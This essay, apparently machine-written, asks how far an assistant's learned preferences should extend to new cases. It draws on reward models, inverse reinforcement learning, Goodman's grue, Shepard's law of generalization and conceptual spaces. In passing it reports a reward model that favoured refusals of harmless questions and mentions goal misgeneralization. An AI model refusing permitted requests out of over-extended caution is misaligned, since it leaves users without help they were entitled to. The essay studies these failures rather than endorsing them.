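# How far should a learned preference generalize to new situations?

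## The question: a preference learned in one setting meets another

Software that acts on someone's behalf has to infer what that person wants from a limited number of instructions, choices and perhaps ratings. The internal estimate it forms is called a *learned preference*. Eventually the system meets a case unlike the ones it learned from. How far the preference should apply to such cases is a practical question for anyone who builds AI assistants, and philosophers and psychologists have worked on versions of it for much longer.

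A woman tells her software assistant to keep her evenings free of meetings. For some weeks it declines colleagues' invitations for seven or eight o'clock, and she is content. Then a hospital calls at nine one evening about her father and asks her to join a call with the doctor that night. A month later, in winter, she flies from New York to Tokyo, and a client proposes to meet at nine in the morning, which is seven in the evening at home. In spring her firm buys a program that can attend a meeting in her place, take notes and answer simple questions, and a colleague books it for eight in the evening. Did her instruction cover any of these cases?

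Most people would put the hospital through without hesitating. The Tokyo meeting looks harmless if she wanted her evenings for rest, but less so if she wanted them for her children, who will be eating dinner at that hour and hoping she calls. The stand-in is harder still, because when she gave the instruction she didn't know that a meeting could go ahead in her name without taking up her evening.

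The *scope* of a preference is the set of situations to which it applies. *Over-extension* is applying a preference where the person would not want it applied, as when the assistant refuses the hospital's call. *Under-extension* is failing to apply it where she would want it, as when the assistant declines every "meeting" but accepts an eight o'clock "workshop" because the word "meeting" isn't in the invitation. She will see the workshop on her calendar and complain, but she may never hear about the refused call, so the over-extension is harder for her to catch.

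*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) defines two related terms from machine learning. A model overgeneralises when it makes a confident false prediction because it ignores a critical difference, and it undergeneralises when a change in the input, even an imperceptible one, alters its behaviour considerably. Predictions can be checked against the facts, but over-extension and under-extension concern a person's wishes, and it is less obvious what would show that a system is wrong about those.

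### Two ways to learn what someone wants

The usual method for language models starts from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same request and picks one. From many such picks a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give every response a score, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to picks. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write it as

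P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

where x is the request, y and y′ are the two responses and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, a lead of three about 95. Training adjusts r until the picks that people actually made come out as probable as possible. The formula makes demands that people often fail to meet, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four of them: preferences run in a consistent order, a single number captures them, only the gap between scores matters, and it makes no difference which annotator does the picking. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex process, with no claim that human values really are single numbers.

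Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward and finds the behaviour that earns the most of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers an agent's objective from its actions in some environment, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes. The assistant might watch the woman handle her own calendar for a year and look for a reward that explains her refusals. It must assume something about how her wants turn into actions, such as that she usually but not always takes the better option, and a wrong assumption can produce a wrong reward. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) apply a version of this method to language models in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They fitted a simple classifier to distinguish 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adult or child readers from a small model's own answers,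 using eight features that included helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. The reward was the classifier's score for how closely an answer resembled GPT-5.1's. Imitation alone gave the small model a 79.0 percent win rate against its original version, and further training on the inferred reward raised that to 85.8 percent. Such a reward can reflect only the differences that its features capture, so without a feature for who is calling, a calendar assistant would have no way to exempt the hospital.

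Either method yields a function that returns a number for any input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports an example of the result. A reward model for harmlessness gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions, such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", while another reward model, which was not used in training, penalized the same refusals. A preference for caution that makes sense for dangerous requests had been over-extended to harmless ones.

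A preference can also be generalized too far from one person to another. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests reward models with four generated responses to each request, in different styles to suit users who want different things from the same task. The best of 24 models chose the right response 49.27 percent of the time.

### Why the examples cannot settle the scope

Suppose the assistant has forty refusals to learn from. Every invitation came from a colleague and fell between six and ten in the evening, and the woman was at home each time. Here are four rules that fit all forty refusals, with what each implies for the new cases.

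| Rule | Hospital call at nine | Nine a.m. in Tokyo, seven p.m. at home | Stand-in at eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls or meetings after six, by the clock where she is | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| No calls or meetings after six, by the clock at home | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| No work that cuts into her rest after the working day | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| No work that keeps her from her children while they are at home and awake | Accept | Refuse | Accept |

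Another forty refusals of the same sort would fit all four rules just as well, and many other rules would fit too. Twenty new yes-or-no situations can be answered in 2^20 ways, a little over a million, and for each of these there is some rule that produces those answers and also matches the whole record so far.

The silly rules do not drop out as evidence accumulates, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1983) proved briefly in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Fix some future time t. Call a thing *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and also grue, since t has yet to come. These emeralds therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for the first emerald that someone digs up after t. In Goodman's words,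 "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." The woman's calendar allows a similar rule, that she wants her evenings free until the end of March and full of meetings from then on, and no refusal before April counts against it.

Goodman argued that favouring simple properties doesn't rule out grue, because what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary one begins with. Grue seems complicated to us because its definition combines two colours and a date. But suppose someone grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where *bleen* means blue if examined before t and otherwise green. They would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so to them our word would be the one with the date in it. Goodman's own solution was that we extend to new cases the words that people have long used successfully to make predictions. Many philosophers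 do not accept this solution, but it still implies that something besides the examples has to choose among the rules that fit them.

The way a trained network extends a learned preference to new situations may be an accident of training rather than anyone's decision. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size on the same data, varying only the random seeds. The 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. On one summarization task, the middle-sized models averaged 69.3 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.7. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of sixteen new responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. The models were small by present standards, with up to three billion parameters, but the disagreement persisted as size increased within that range.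 *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the reward outside the training cases as "largely unconstrained by the data" and finds that single networks sometimes assign spuriously high rewards there.

More data of the same kind would not close the gap. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula recovers the true preferences when those preferences obey it, but their guarantee covers only pairs of options that appear together in the data.

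Skalse and Abate prove a harsher result for rewards learned from behaviour. They consider a system that learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another, where the same actions lead to outcomes with different odds. Under the standard models of behaviour, nothing guarantees that the learned reward will recommend the right actions in the new environment, however small the change. In an invented example, an evening call turns out short half the time and long half the time, and refusing it is worth 0. One reward function values a short call at −1 and a long one at −3. Another values them at +10 and −14. Both average −2, so both explain why she refuses, and watching her refuse more calls can't show which is right. If 60 percent of calls become short, the first average rises to −1.8 and the second to +0.4, so an assistant using the second reward starts to accept. The theorem concerns the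 worst case. A learner that starts out expecting modest numbers would be unlikely to settle on +10 and −14, but it would be relying on an assumption that didn't come from the calendar.

Different examples do help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if a learner can choose the environments in which it watches a person, a small number of them can remove the ambiguity that experiments can remove. The proof assumes that the person always acts optimally and that the learner can set up any environment. An assistant can't stage a family emergency to see what its owner does, but one week of watching her travel would still teach it more about time zones than another year of evenings at home.

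### What "should" means here

We can find out how a system extends a preference by training it, giving it new cases and recording what it does. Sometimes the system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Psychologists study how people generalize, too. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2025), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, review decades of experiments on whether people go by explicit rules or by resemblance to past cases, and conclude that the most successful theories now combine the two. These findings describe how systems and people generalize, but they don't establish what the assistant should do with the hospital. People also overgeneralize, and Ilievski and colleagues give stereotyping as an example, so a machine that generalized exactly as people do would copy some of their mistakes.

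Philosophers encountered this gap when studying induction. Critics of David Hume complained that he had explained where our predictions come from but not what justifies them. Nelson Goodman thought the complaint was overdone. On his view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman*, we justify rules of inference by their fit with the particular inferences we accept, and those inferences by their fit with the rules, adjusting both until they agree. John Rawls later named this procedure reflective equilibrium. It is a reasonable account of how a person puts her own thinking in order, but it is less useful for an assistant, which could make its rules and verdicts fit each other perfectly and still be wrong about what its owner wants.

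"What its owner wants" can mean what she would say if asked, what she would want on reflection, or what would in fact serve her. These are the same for the hospital call but may differ for the stand-in. If she is asked without warning whether a program may sit in for her at eight, she may well say no, because it is a meeting and it is in the evening. With time to think, she may notice that her evening stays free and say yes. With more time, she may realize that colleagues will expect her to have read the notes by morning, and go back to no. She may also already work sixty hours a week and be better off with fewer meetings of every kind, which she would deny both on the spot and after thinking it over.

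Her answer when asked is useful because the assistant can observe it, but it shifts with the wording of the question and the time of day. Ilievski and colleagues point out that human intentions are not always well formed or stable, and that the information an AI system provides can influence them, so an assistant that asks a leading question may help create the wish it then carries out. Her reflective judgement is steadier, but nobody can observe it in advance, and it depends on which facts she considers and when she stops reflecting. Going by her interests protects her when she is misinformed, but it requires someone to decide what is good for her, and an assistant with that power could overrule a plain instruction in her name. For something that is her own business, like her calendar, her reflective judgement seems to be the right target, with her answer when asked ordinarily the best evidence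 of it. Her interests matter more when the stakes are high and the assistant can't reach her.

Researchers and philosophers have proposed four ways for a system to handle cases its examples don't cover. It can extend the preference to a new case to the degree that the case resembles the old ones, in line with the psychologist Roger Shepard's law that people generalize a response less as cases become less similar. It can look for the reasons behind the preference, perhaps her rest or her children, and act on those. It can revise the concepts she used to express the preference, since "meeting" no longer refers to one kind of thing once a program can attend for her. Or it can apply the preference only to the kind of evening she taught it on, and ask her about other cases.

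## First answer: extend a preference as far as the new case resembles the old

The simplest way to extend a preference to a new case is by resemblance. A diner who liked a medium-hot curry will probably like one that is slightly hotter, but we can be much less sure that she would like one that is far hotter. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed that generalization weakens with decreasing similarity along the same curve for every kind of stimulus and every intelligent creature. If he was right, a system could use the curve to set how quickly its confidence falls as new cases become less like its examples. Experiments can test whether people and animals follow the curve, but they can't establish whether an assistant should follow it.

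The *generalization gradient* is the curve showing how the tendency to carry a response over falls as distance from the learned case grows. In Shepard's law it has the form

g(d) = e^(−kd),

where d is the distance and k sets how steeply the curve falls. Each further step of the same length multiplies the tendency by the same fraction. If one step halves it, two steps leave a quarter and three an eighth, so most of the loss comes close to the learned case.

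### Measuring distance by mistakes

Shepard measured the distance in the formula in a *psychological space*, a map on which things that a person treats alike lie close together. He drew the map from people's mistakes. He didn't use physical distance because it can differ from how similar things seem to people. *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (Shepard, 2001) gives the example of color: people see red as closer to blue than to green, even though red and blue light lie near opposite ends of the visible spectrum.

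The experimenter teaches people a separate response for each stimulus, such as a name for each speech sound, then plays the sounds and records the answers. Write p_ij for the share of trials on which stimulus i draws the response that belongs to stimulus j. Shepard turned these shares into a single similarity for each pair:

s_ij = √(p_ij · p_ji / (p_ii · p_jj)).

Suppose listeners mistake "d" for "b" on 20 percent of trials and "b" for "d" on 5 percent, and get each sound right on 80 percent. The similarity is √(0.20 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.80)), or 0.125.

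Multidimensional scaling, a technique Shepard pioneered, then searches for an arrangement of points, in as few dimensions as will work, that places more similar pairs closer together. It uses only the order of the similarities. The technique assumes that similarity falls with distance but doesn't assume how, so a plot of similarity against distance could show a straight line, a sudden drop or a curve.

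Shepard repeatedly found curves close to the exponential. *The generalized universal law of generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) reviews the evidence, which includes confusions between speech sounds, between circles of different sizes, between Morse code signals, and between colours in people and pigeons. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (Cheng, 2000) reports the predicted curve in bees, for both the distance from a landmark and the direction to it.

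Most of this work used small sets of simple, artificial stimuli, partly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of stimuli. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) used photographs instead, 120 each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They combined 214,200 existing judgments of how similar two pictures were with 390,819 new judgments about inference from 2,406 people in the United States. For example, people judged how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain enzyme if the animal in another picture had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could answer from knowledge of biology. For each set of judgments, the researchers built a four-dimensional map of the pictures and compared how well different curves fitted the fall in ratings with distance.

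The exponential fit better than a straight line in all six comparisons. For fruits, it explained 57.5 percent of the variation in similarity, against 44.1 percent for the line, and 32.0 percent against 30.1 on the enzyme question. A much more flexible curve improved on the exponential by less than one percentage point in every comparison, and a quadratic did almost as well. The results from the photographs are therefore good evidence that the gradient is steep at first and flatter later, but weaker evidence that it is exactly exponential.

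Judgments of similarity and judgments about the enzyme correlated at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables, so similarity ratings can be a poor guide to what people would infer from one thing to another. Some of that gap is noise, since people disagreed a good deal about vegetables and enzymes. The study also didn't measure preferences. Marjieh and colleagues expect that other properties may involve other kinds of reasoning, and a liking for strawberries could well generalize differently from a belief about an enzyme.

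Some experiments also contradict the exponential. Chater and Vitányi cite many data sets in which confusions follow a bell-shaped curve, e^(−d²). At half a unit of distance, this curve gives 0.78 and the exponential gives 0.61. At two units, they give 0.02 and 0.14. An assistant using the bell-shaped curve would therefore extend a preference more readily to near cases and hardly at all to distant ones. Shepard replied that his law concerns stimuli people can easily distinguish, and that the bell shape appears when they have trouble telling stimuli apart, because errors of perception usually have that distribution. That seems plausible, and preferences meet his condition, since the woman can easily tell a hospital from a client.

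### Why the curve has that shape

Shepard's explanation starts with an animal that eats an unfamiliar berry and finds it good. The berry belongs to a kind whose hidden genetic makeup determines whether it is edible. This kind occupies a *consequential region* on the animal's map, an area where everything shares some consequence. The animal knows one point inside the region, but not how large the region is or where its boundaries are. To generalize, it must decide whether a new object belongs to the same kind. It can therefore treat a red apple and a green apple as food even though it sees that their colors differ.

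Suppose the space has one dimension and the region is an interval of length s that covers the known point, with every such position equally likely. A second point at distance d falls inside the same interval with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. An interval three units long, for example, includes a point one unit away with probability 2/3 and a point two units away with probability 1/3. For any given length, the probability therefore falls in a straight line as d increases, reaching zero when d equals s.

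The animal doesn't know the length, so it has to average these lines. The short intervals drop out first, which makes the average fall quickly near the known point, and further out only the long intervals remain and the fall slows. This happens whatever probabilities the animal gives to the different lengths. One choice gives Shepard's law exactly. If lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/k before the animal eats anything, then the intervals that cover its berry have the density q(s) = k² s e^(−ks), with the extra s because a long interval is more likely to cover any given point. Averaging gives

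g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/s) q(s) ds = e^(−kd),

where the integral runs over all lengths greater than d. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, report the same pattern for the theory in general. Any reasonable beliefs about size produce a nearly exponential gradient, and the beliefs that build in the least information produce an exactly exponential one.

On this account, animals generalize as an ideal reasoner would in a world where things fall into kinds. The law could therefore be a standard for how to generalize as well as a description of how animals do it, but only for things whose similarity can be represented as distance on a map.

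Many objects of preference are hard to place on a map. An invitation has a sender, an hour and a purpose, and how these relate to one another matters as much as any of them alone. Chater and Vitányi raise the same difficulty about birds, Shakespearean speeches and court cases. They replace distance on a map with the length of the shortest computer program that turns either item's description into the other's. A photograph and its negative are far apart when compared dot by dot, but very close by this measure, because a single instruction swaps black and white. They prove that, with this distance, a version of Shepard's law holds for randomly chosen items with probability approaching one, provided that the probabilities of confusing one item with another are computable.

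No program can calculate this distance in general, though Chater and Vitányi note that scaled-down versions have proved useful. The measure also ignores, by design, the goals of whoever is judging, which is a bigger problem for an assistant. "Call from Dr. Lee, sales" and "Call from Dr. Lee, oncology" differ by one word, so a very short program converts one into the other, but the two calls are very different to a woman whose father is ill.

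### Several examples, and how they were chosen

Shepard's derivation covers one example and one new case, but an assistant usually has many examples. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, two cognitive scientists, extended the theory to deal with them. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, describe how their model keeps the unknown region and treats the search for it as Bayesian inference. The learner begins with a list of hypotheses, each of them a set of cases that the preference might cover. It gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h), and after seeing the examples X it revises these by Bayes' rule:

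P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) · P(h).

The probability that the preference covers a new case y is the sum of P(h | X) over every hypothesis that contains y. If the hypotheses that contain level 8 on a spice scale have a total probability of 30 percent, the chance that the diner likes level 8 is 30 percent.

The term P(X | h) depends on how the examples were chosen. Under *weak sampling*, a process unrelated to the preference picks the cases, and the learner then finds out whether the person likes them. A hypothesis gets a likelihood of 1 if it contains all the liked cases and 0 otherwise. Under *strong sampling*, someone draws the examples at random from inside the region. A region with |h| members then produces any particular example with probability 1/|h|, and n examples with probability 1/|h|ⁿ. Among hypotheses that fit the examples, narrower ones therefore gain weight as examples accumulate, which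 is called the *size principle*.

Suppose spice runs from level 1 to level 10 and the diner likes some unbroken range of levels. The waiter considers all 55 possible ranges equally likely, then learns that the diner likes level 5. Thirty of the ranges contain level 5, and fifteen of those also contain level 8, so under weak sampling the chance that she likes level 8 is 15/30, or 0.50. Under strong sampling, the waiter divides each range's weight by its size, which lowers the chance to 0.32. The table continues the calculation for more examples.

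| Levels she is known to like | How the examples arose | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Weak sampling | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | Strong sampling | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 4, 5, 6 | Weak sampling | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4, 5, 6 | Strong sampling | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 4, 5, 6, each twice | Weak sampling | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
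| 4, 5, 6, each twice | Strong sampling | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

When the waiter learns that she also likes levels 4 and 6, the chance for level 8 rises from 0.50 to 0.60 under weak sampling. Level 6 rules out every range that stops at 5, and twelve of the twenty remaining ranges reach level 8. Strong sampling rules out the same ranges, but the chance falls from 0.32 to 0.27, because three examples so close together would be something of a coincidence if her range were wide. Each example favours the range 4–6, which has three levels, over the range 1–10, which has ten, by a factor of 10/3. Three examples favour the narrow range by 37 to 1 and six by nearly 1,400 to 1, so the chance for level 8 drops to 0.07 when she has liked each of the three levels twice.

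The same three liked dishes can thus be a reason to extend the preference or to restrict it, and the waiter has to know how they came to be on her table to tell which. Weak sampling is about right if the kitchen chose them without considering her tastes, and strong sampling is if she tried every level and picked three at random from those she enjoys. Neither model fits well if she named her three favourites, because favourites cluster around what she likes best and show little about the most she will tolerate. The dishes would also cluster if the restaurant served nothing above level 6, and she could eat there for years without revealing anything about level 8.

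Learners often have to infer how their examples were chosen. *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* presents a Bayesian model in which the learner observes neither the sampling process nor how far a property extends, and has to take both into account. When the learner has a few positive examples, the sample's size and make-up can guide how far to generalize only under strong sampling, where examples are drawn from the things that have the property.

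The woman's calendar shows how much the sampling assumption matters. Suppose that "refuse all evening calls" covers twice as many calls as "refuse evening calls from colleagues". If her forty examples, all from colleagues, had been drawn at random from the calls she wants refused, as strong sampling assumes, they would favour the narrower hypothesis by 2⁴⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. In fact she refused whatever requests arrived, and only colleagues happened to send any. Her refusals therefore favour neither hypothesis, and an assistant that assumed strong sampling would be almost certain of something it had no evidence for. Repetition can mislead it in the same way, because thirty refusals of the same weekly meeting are closer to one example than to thirty.

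Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between two responses. These comparisons look more like weak sampling, since people judge whatever responses the developers show them. Answers that people write themselves as examples of good behaviour are closer to strong sampling, though writers may choose typical cases or their best ones.

The effect of more examples can also depend on whether the learner has seen a contrasting category, such as rejected cases. Hendrickson and colleagues compared people who saw examples of one category with people who saw examples of two, using the same materials and ways of answering. With one category, more examples made people draw its limits more tightly, as the size principle predicts. With two, more examples of one category made people extend it towards the other. Exemplar models, a standard type of theory of categorization, predict the second result.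 They add up a new item's similarity to every stored example of each category, so adding examples to a category raises that category's total. Neither the size principle nor exemplar models naturally account for both results, and in a third experiment the effect of adding examples changed with what people read about how the items had been selected. An assistant that sees only refused invitations has examples of one category, while one that also sees accepted invitations has examples of two, so it would be unwise to apply the size principle to both without checking.

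### From resemblance to rules

This arithmetic can produce an all-or-nothing pattern as well as a gradient. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum told eight people that a computer program accepted certain numbers below 100, showed them some of those numbers, and asked how likely the program was to accept thirty others. After seeing only 16, people spread their guesses widely, with slightly higher ratings for 8, which shares mathematical properties with 16, and for 17, which is near it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two close to certain and everything else close to zero. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, they gave ratings that fell smoothly on either side of the examples.

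One calculation reproduces all three patterns. There are fifty even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so a single example favours the powers of two by about 8 to 1, and four examples favour them by about 4,800 to 1. One hypothesis then has nearly all the weight, so the sum over hypotheses looks like a rule. When the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20, many intervals of nearly the same size remain plausible, such as 16–23 and 15–24, so the sum looks like a similarity gradient. Tenenbaum's model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74 percent for a version that ignored the sizes of the hypotheses and 47 percent for a version that always adopted the narrowest fitting rule.

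The change can come quickly. In another experiment, people saw photographs of objects with invented names. After seeing one dalmatian called a "blicket", they made graded guesses about which other things were blickets, but after three dalmatians they mostly kept the word for dalmatians. Three examples were enough because the next wider category, dogs, is so much larger. Tenenbaum found that it took about fifty examples to converge on the narrowest region when the possible regions overlap densely, as ranges of a continuous quantity do. A person's preferences probably include both kinds. How warm she likes her office is a matter of degree, while her refusal to take calls from recruiters applies to an obvious category, so a few examples may be enough.

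The size principle sometimes favors the silly rules that Goodman worried about. "Powers of two, except 4 and 32" fits the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, and because it has only four members, the size principle favors it over "powers of two" by about 5 to 1. People reject it anyway, so they must have thought it very unlikely before they saw any numbers. An assistant would need similar prior probabilities.

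### From a law about minds to a rule for assistants

The case for using Shepard's law as a standard for learned preferences is that it describes what a rational learner would conclude. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The cases that a preference covers form a region in some space.
2. The system has that space roughly right and knows how its examples came about.
3. It does not know where the region ends, so it should spread its belief over all the regions that fit and add up those that contain the new case.
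4. The resulting probability falls as the new case gets further from the examples.
5. A system should extend a preference in proportion to the probability that the preference covers the new case.

Given the first two premises, the third follows from ordinary probability theory, and the fourth follows when the regions are connected. The problems are at the beginning and end of the argument.

It is easy to accept that a region exists for berries. The plant's genes determined whether it was edible before the animal arrived, so the animal's guess is either right or wrong. Spice is nearly as clear a case, because the diner will know whether she likes the dish as soon as she tastes it. But the woman with the stand-in program may have no settled wish for the assistant to discover. Defining the region as the cases she would want covered on reflection gives the assistant something to estimate, but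 removes the reason to expect the region to have a convenient shape.

Shepard and Kannappan argue that natural selection would favour maps on which natural kinds form regions that are not, on the whole, stretched in any particular direction. No similar process has fitted a map to one woman's calendar. The hospital's call at nine resembles the calls she refuses in its hour, its length and the device it arrives on, so it may be an exception deep inside the region of calls to refuse. Experience can reshape a map. In one of Shepard and Kannappan's simulations, a network learned ten responses that all shared the same boundaries, and a new response then generalized less across those boundaries. But the reshaping took 400 rounds of training for each response, far longer than learning the responses, and few owners would correct an assistant that often. What sets the map's dimensions in the first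 place is a separate question.

Some preferences also have limits that a person set on purpose. Suppose the woman lets her assistant spend up to fifty dollars without checking with her. A fifty-one-dollar purchase is very similar to a fifty-dollar one, so a pure similarity rule would extend most of the permission to it. The Bayesian version can avoid this because her instruction rules out every hypothesis that reaches past fifty dollars, but then the limit comes from her instruction rather than from the gradient.

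Preferences also come in degrees, which a region can't represent because it only has an inside and an outside. Wu and colleagues treat predicting enjoyment from spiciness as learning a function that gives an amount of enjoyment for each level. If the diner's ratings have risen steadily from level 2 to level 5, a straight line through them predicts that she will enjoy level 8 more than anything she has eaten so far. Resemblance to level 5 gives no basis for that prediction. They also describe Gaussian process regression, which uses the similarity between levels to predict an amount of enjoyment and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. An assistant could do more with those two figures than with the chance that a dish lies inside a region.

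Even if none of this matters in a particular case and the assistant's probability is exactly right, the last premise doesn't follow from the others. Those premises concern what the assistant should believe about the woman's wishes, and it needs a further principle to decide what it should do on her behalf. It might be 95 percent sure that she would love a certain coat, yet she has not asked it to buy her one. Carstensen (2025) notes that the law, if it is universal, should also apply to artificial systems, but that would only describe how they generalize.

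Extending a preference "in proportion to" a probability is also ambiguous. It could mean acting on the preference that often, much as a pigeon pecks less often at a less familiar colour. This would be a mistake for an assistant. If the chance that the diner likes level 8 is 0.27 and both errors are equally bad, never serving it is right 73 percent of the time, while serving it at random on 27 percent of occasions is right only 61 percent of the time.

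The first answer could instead mean applying the preference less strongly to less similar cases, but that confuses how likely the woman is to care with how much she would care. She would object strongly if her assistant passed her father's medical records to a colleague. A new kind of record, such as a log from his sleep monitor, may look quite unlike the old ones, so the assistant could reasonably doubt whether her objection covers it, but if it does, she will object just as strongly.

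A better reading is that the assistant should consider both how likely the preference is to apply and how bad each mistake would be. The gradient is still useful, because the assistant needs that probability, but equally similar cases can then call for different actions. Suppose the assistant is 95 percent sure that her instruction covers a call at nine in the evening from a number it doesn't recognize. If it wrongly puts the call through, she loses a few minutes. If it wrongly refuses, she may miss the doctor, which we can suppose she would consider a hundred times worse. The assistant should then refuse only if it is more than 99 percent sure, so it should put the call through unless it can ask her first.

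## What makes two situations similar, and whether machines judge it as people do

An assistant that extends preferences by resemblance needs a measure of how similar two cases are. Shepard inferred similarity from how often people confused two things, but people confuse a hospital with a client too rarely to provide such data. The assistant also needs to know which differences between calls matter, such as the hour or the caller, and ideally these would be the differences that matter to the woman.

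### Concepts as regions of a space

In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (2004), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors presents his influential theory of how people organize such comparisons. He describes a *conceptual space* made up of *quality dimensions*, the ways in which people find things alike or different, such as temperature, weight and pitch. As on Shepard's maps, objects are points, and similar objects lie close together.

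The dimensions can have shapes other than a straight line. Hue runs in a circle. Pitch runs from low to high, but a note sounds like its octave despite the many notes between them, because it shares more harmonics with its octave than with any other note. Some dimensions only sort things into classes. For example, biologists arrange species in a family tree, where the distance between two species is the length of the path connecting them. A whale is closer to a rat than to a fish on that tree.

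Gärdenfors thinks that people are born with some dimensions and learn others. Experiments by Jean Piaget and his followers indicate that until about age five, children have no separate dimension for volume and confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the container. Culture and science add further dimensions, as when Newton distinguished mass from weight. A four-year-old who asks for more juice may be happier with a tall, thin glass than with a wide one that holds more, and an adult who doesn't know how the child compares glasses will generalize the child's preference wrongly.

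In this theory, a concept is a region of the space. Gärdenfors calls a concept natural only if its region is *convex*, meaning that every point between two members is also a member. Scholz (2025), in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, describes how such regions can arise from *prototypes*, the most typical members of each concept. Each point belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype, and the resulting division of the space is called a Voronoi tessellation. A reddish orange then counts as red if it is closer to typical red than to typical orange.

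If distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, these regions are always convex. A point x is at least as close to prototype p as to prototype q when

|x − p|² ≤ |x − q|², which simplifies to 2x · (q − p) ≤ |q|² − |p|².

The squared terms in x cancel, so the boundary is flat. If two points are on p's side of a flat boundary, everything between them is too. The region around p consists of the points on p's side of every such boundary, so it is convex. Other ways of measuring distance can produce regions that are not convex.

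The main reason to expect concepts to be convex is that people have limited memories, so they need categories that are informative but simple, and cohesive regions are a good compromise. Scholz lists studies of color categories and of deep neural networks among the evidence for the theory, though his own arguments assume that it is empirically successful.

### What convexity implies for a preference

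If the cases that a person likes form a convex region, then a person who likes two cases also likes everything between them. The waiter in the previous section relied on this by considering only unbroken ranges of spice. Once the diner had enjoyed levels 4 and 6, the waiter could be certain that the diner would like level 5. Without convexity, the waiter would have had to consider all 1,024 sets of levels. If these had seemed equally likely, learning that the diner liked levels 4 and 6 would have left a 50% chance that the diner would like level 5.

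The assumption therefore makes many questions unnecessary, but it is sometimes false. Many people like coffee hot or iced but can't stand it lukewarm. If iced coffee is typically 5 degrees Celsius, lukewarm coffee 35 and hot coffee 65, the boundaries fall halfway between them, at 20 and 50 degrees, and each of the three concepts is a convex stretch of the scale. The preference includes the two outer stretches but not the middle one. A preference that combines several convex concepts therefore need not be convex itself.

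Changing the map can often fix this. Suppose a parent takes work calls at four in the afternoon and at half past nine at night but refuses them at seven. The accepted calls form two separate groups when arranged by time, with the refused calls between them, but arranging calls by how much the children need the parent at that moment puts all the accepted ones at the low end and the refused ones at the high end. Convexity holds on this second map, which is also closer to the parent's reason.

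But the repair is too easy, because any pattern of likes becomes convex if we add a dimension for whether the person likes the case. Convexity can help an assistant predict a preference only if something other than the preference fixes the dimensions first. When an assistant finds a rejected case between two accepted ones, it can't tell from that alone whether the preference has a gap or the map lacks a dimension.

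### Similarity that depends on the order

The psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity is a kind of distance. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, but people's judgments of similarity aren't reliably symmetric. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, recounts Tversky's best-known example, that people typically judge Tel Aviv to be more similar to New York than New York is to Tel Aviv. Researchers have found the same kind of asymmetry in judgments of faces, countries, colors, rectangles and Morse code signals.

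Tversky treated objects as sets of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, one version of his model gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = f(A ∩ B) / [f(A ∩ B) + α f(A − B) + β f(B − A)],

where f measures how much a set of features matters. The first term covers the shared features, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. Tversky assumed that in the question "How similar is a to b?" people attend more to a, the subject of the sentence, so α is larger than β.

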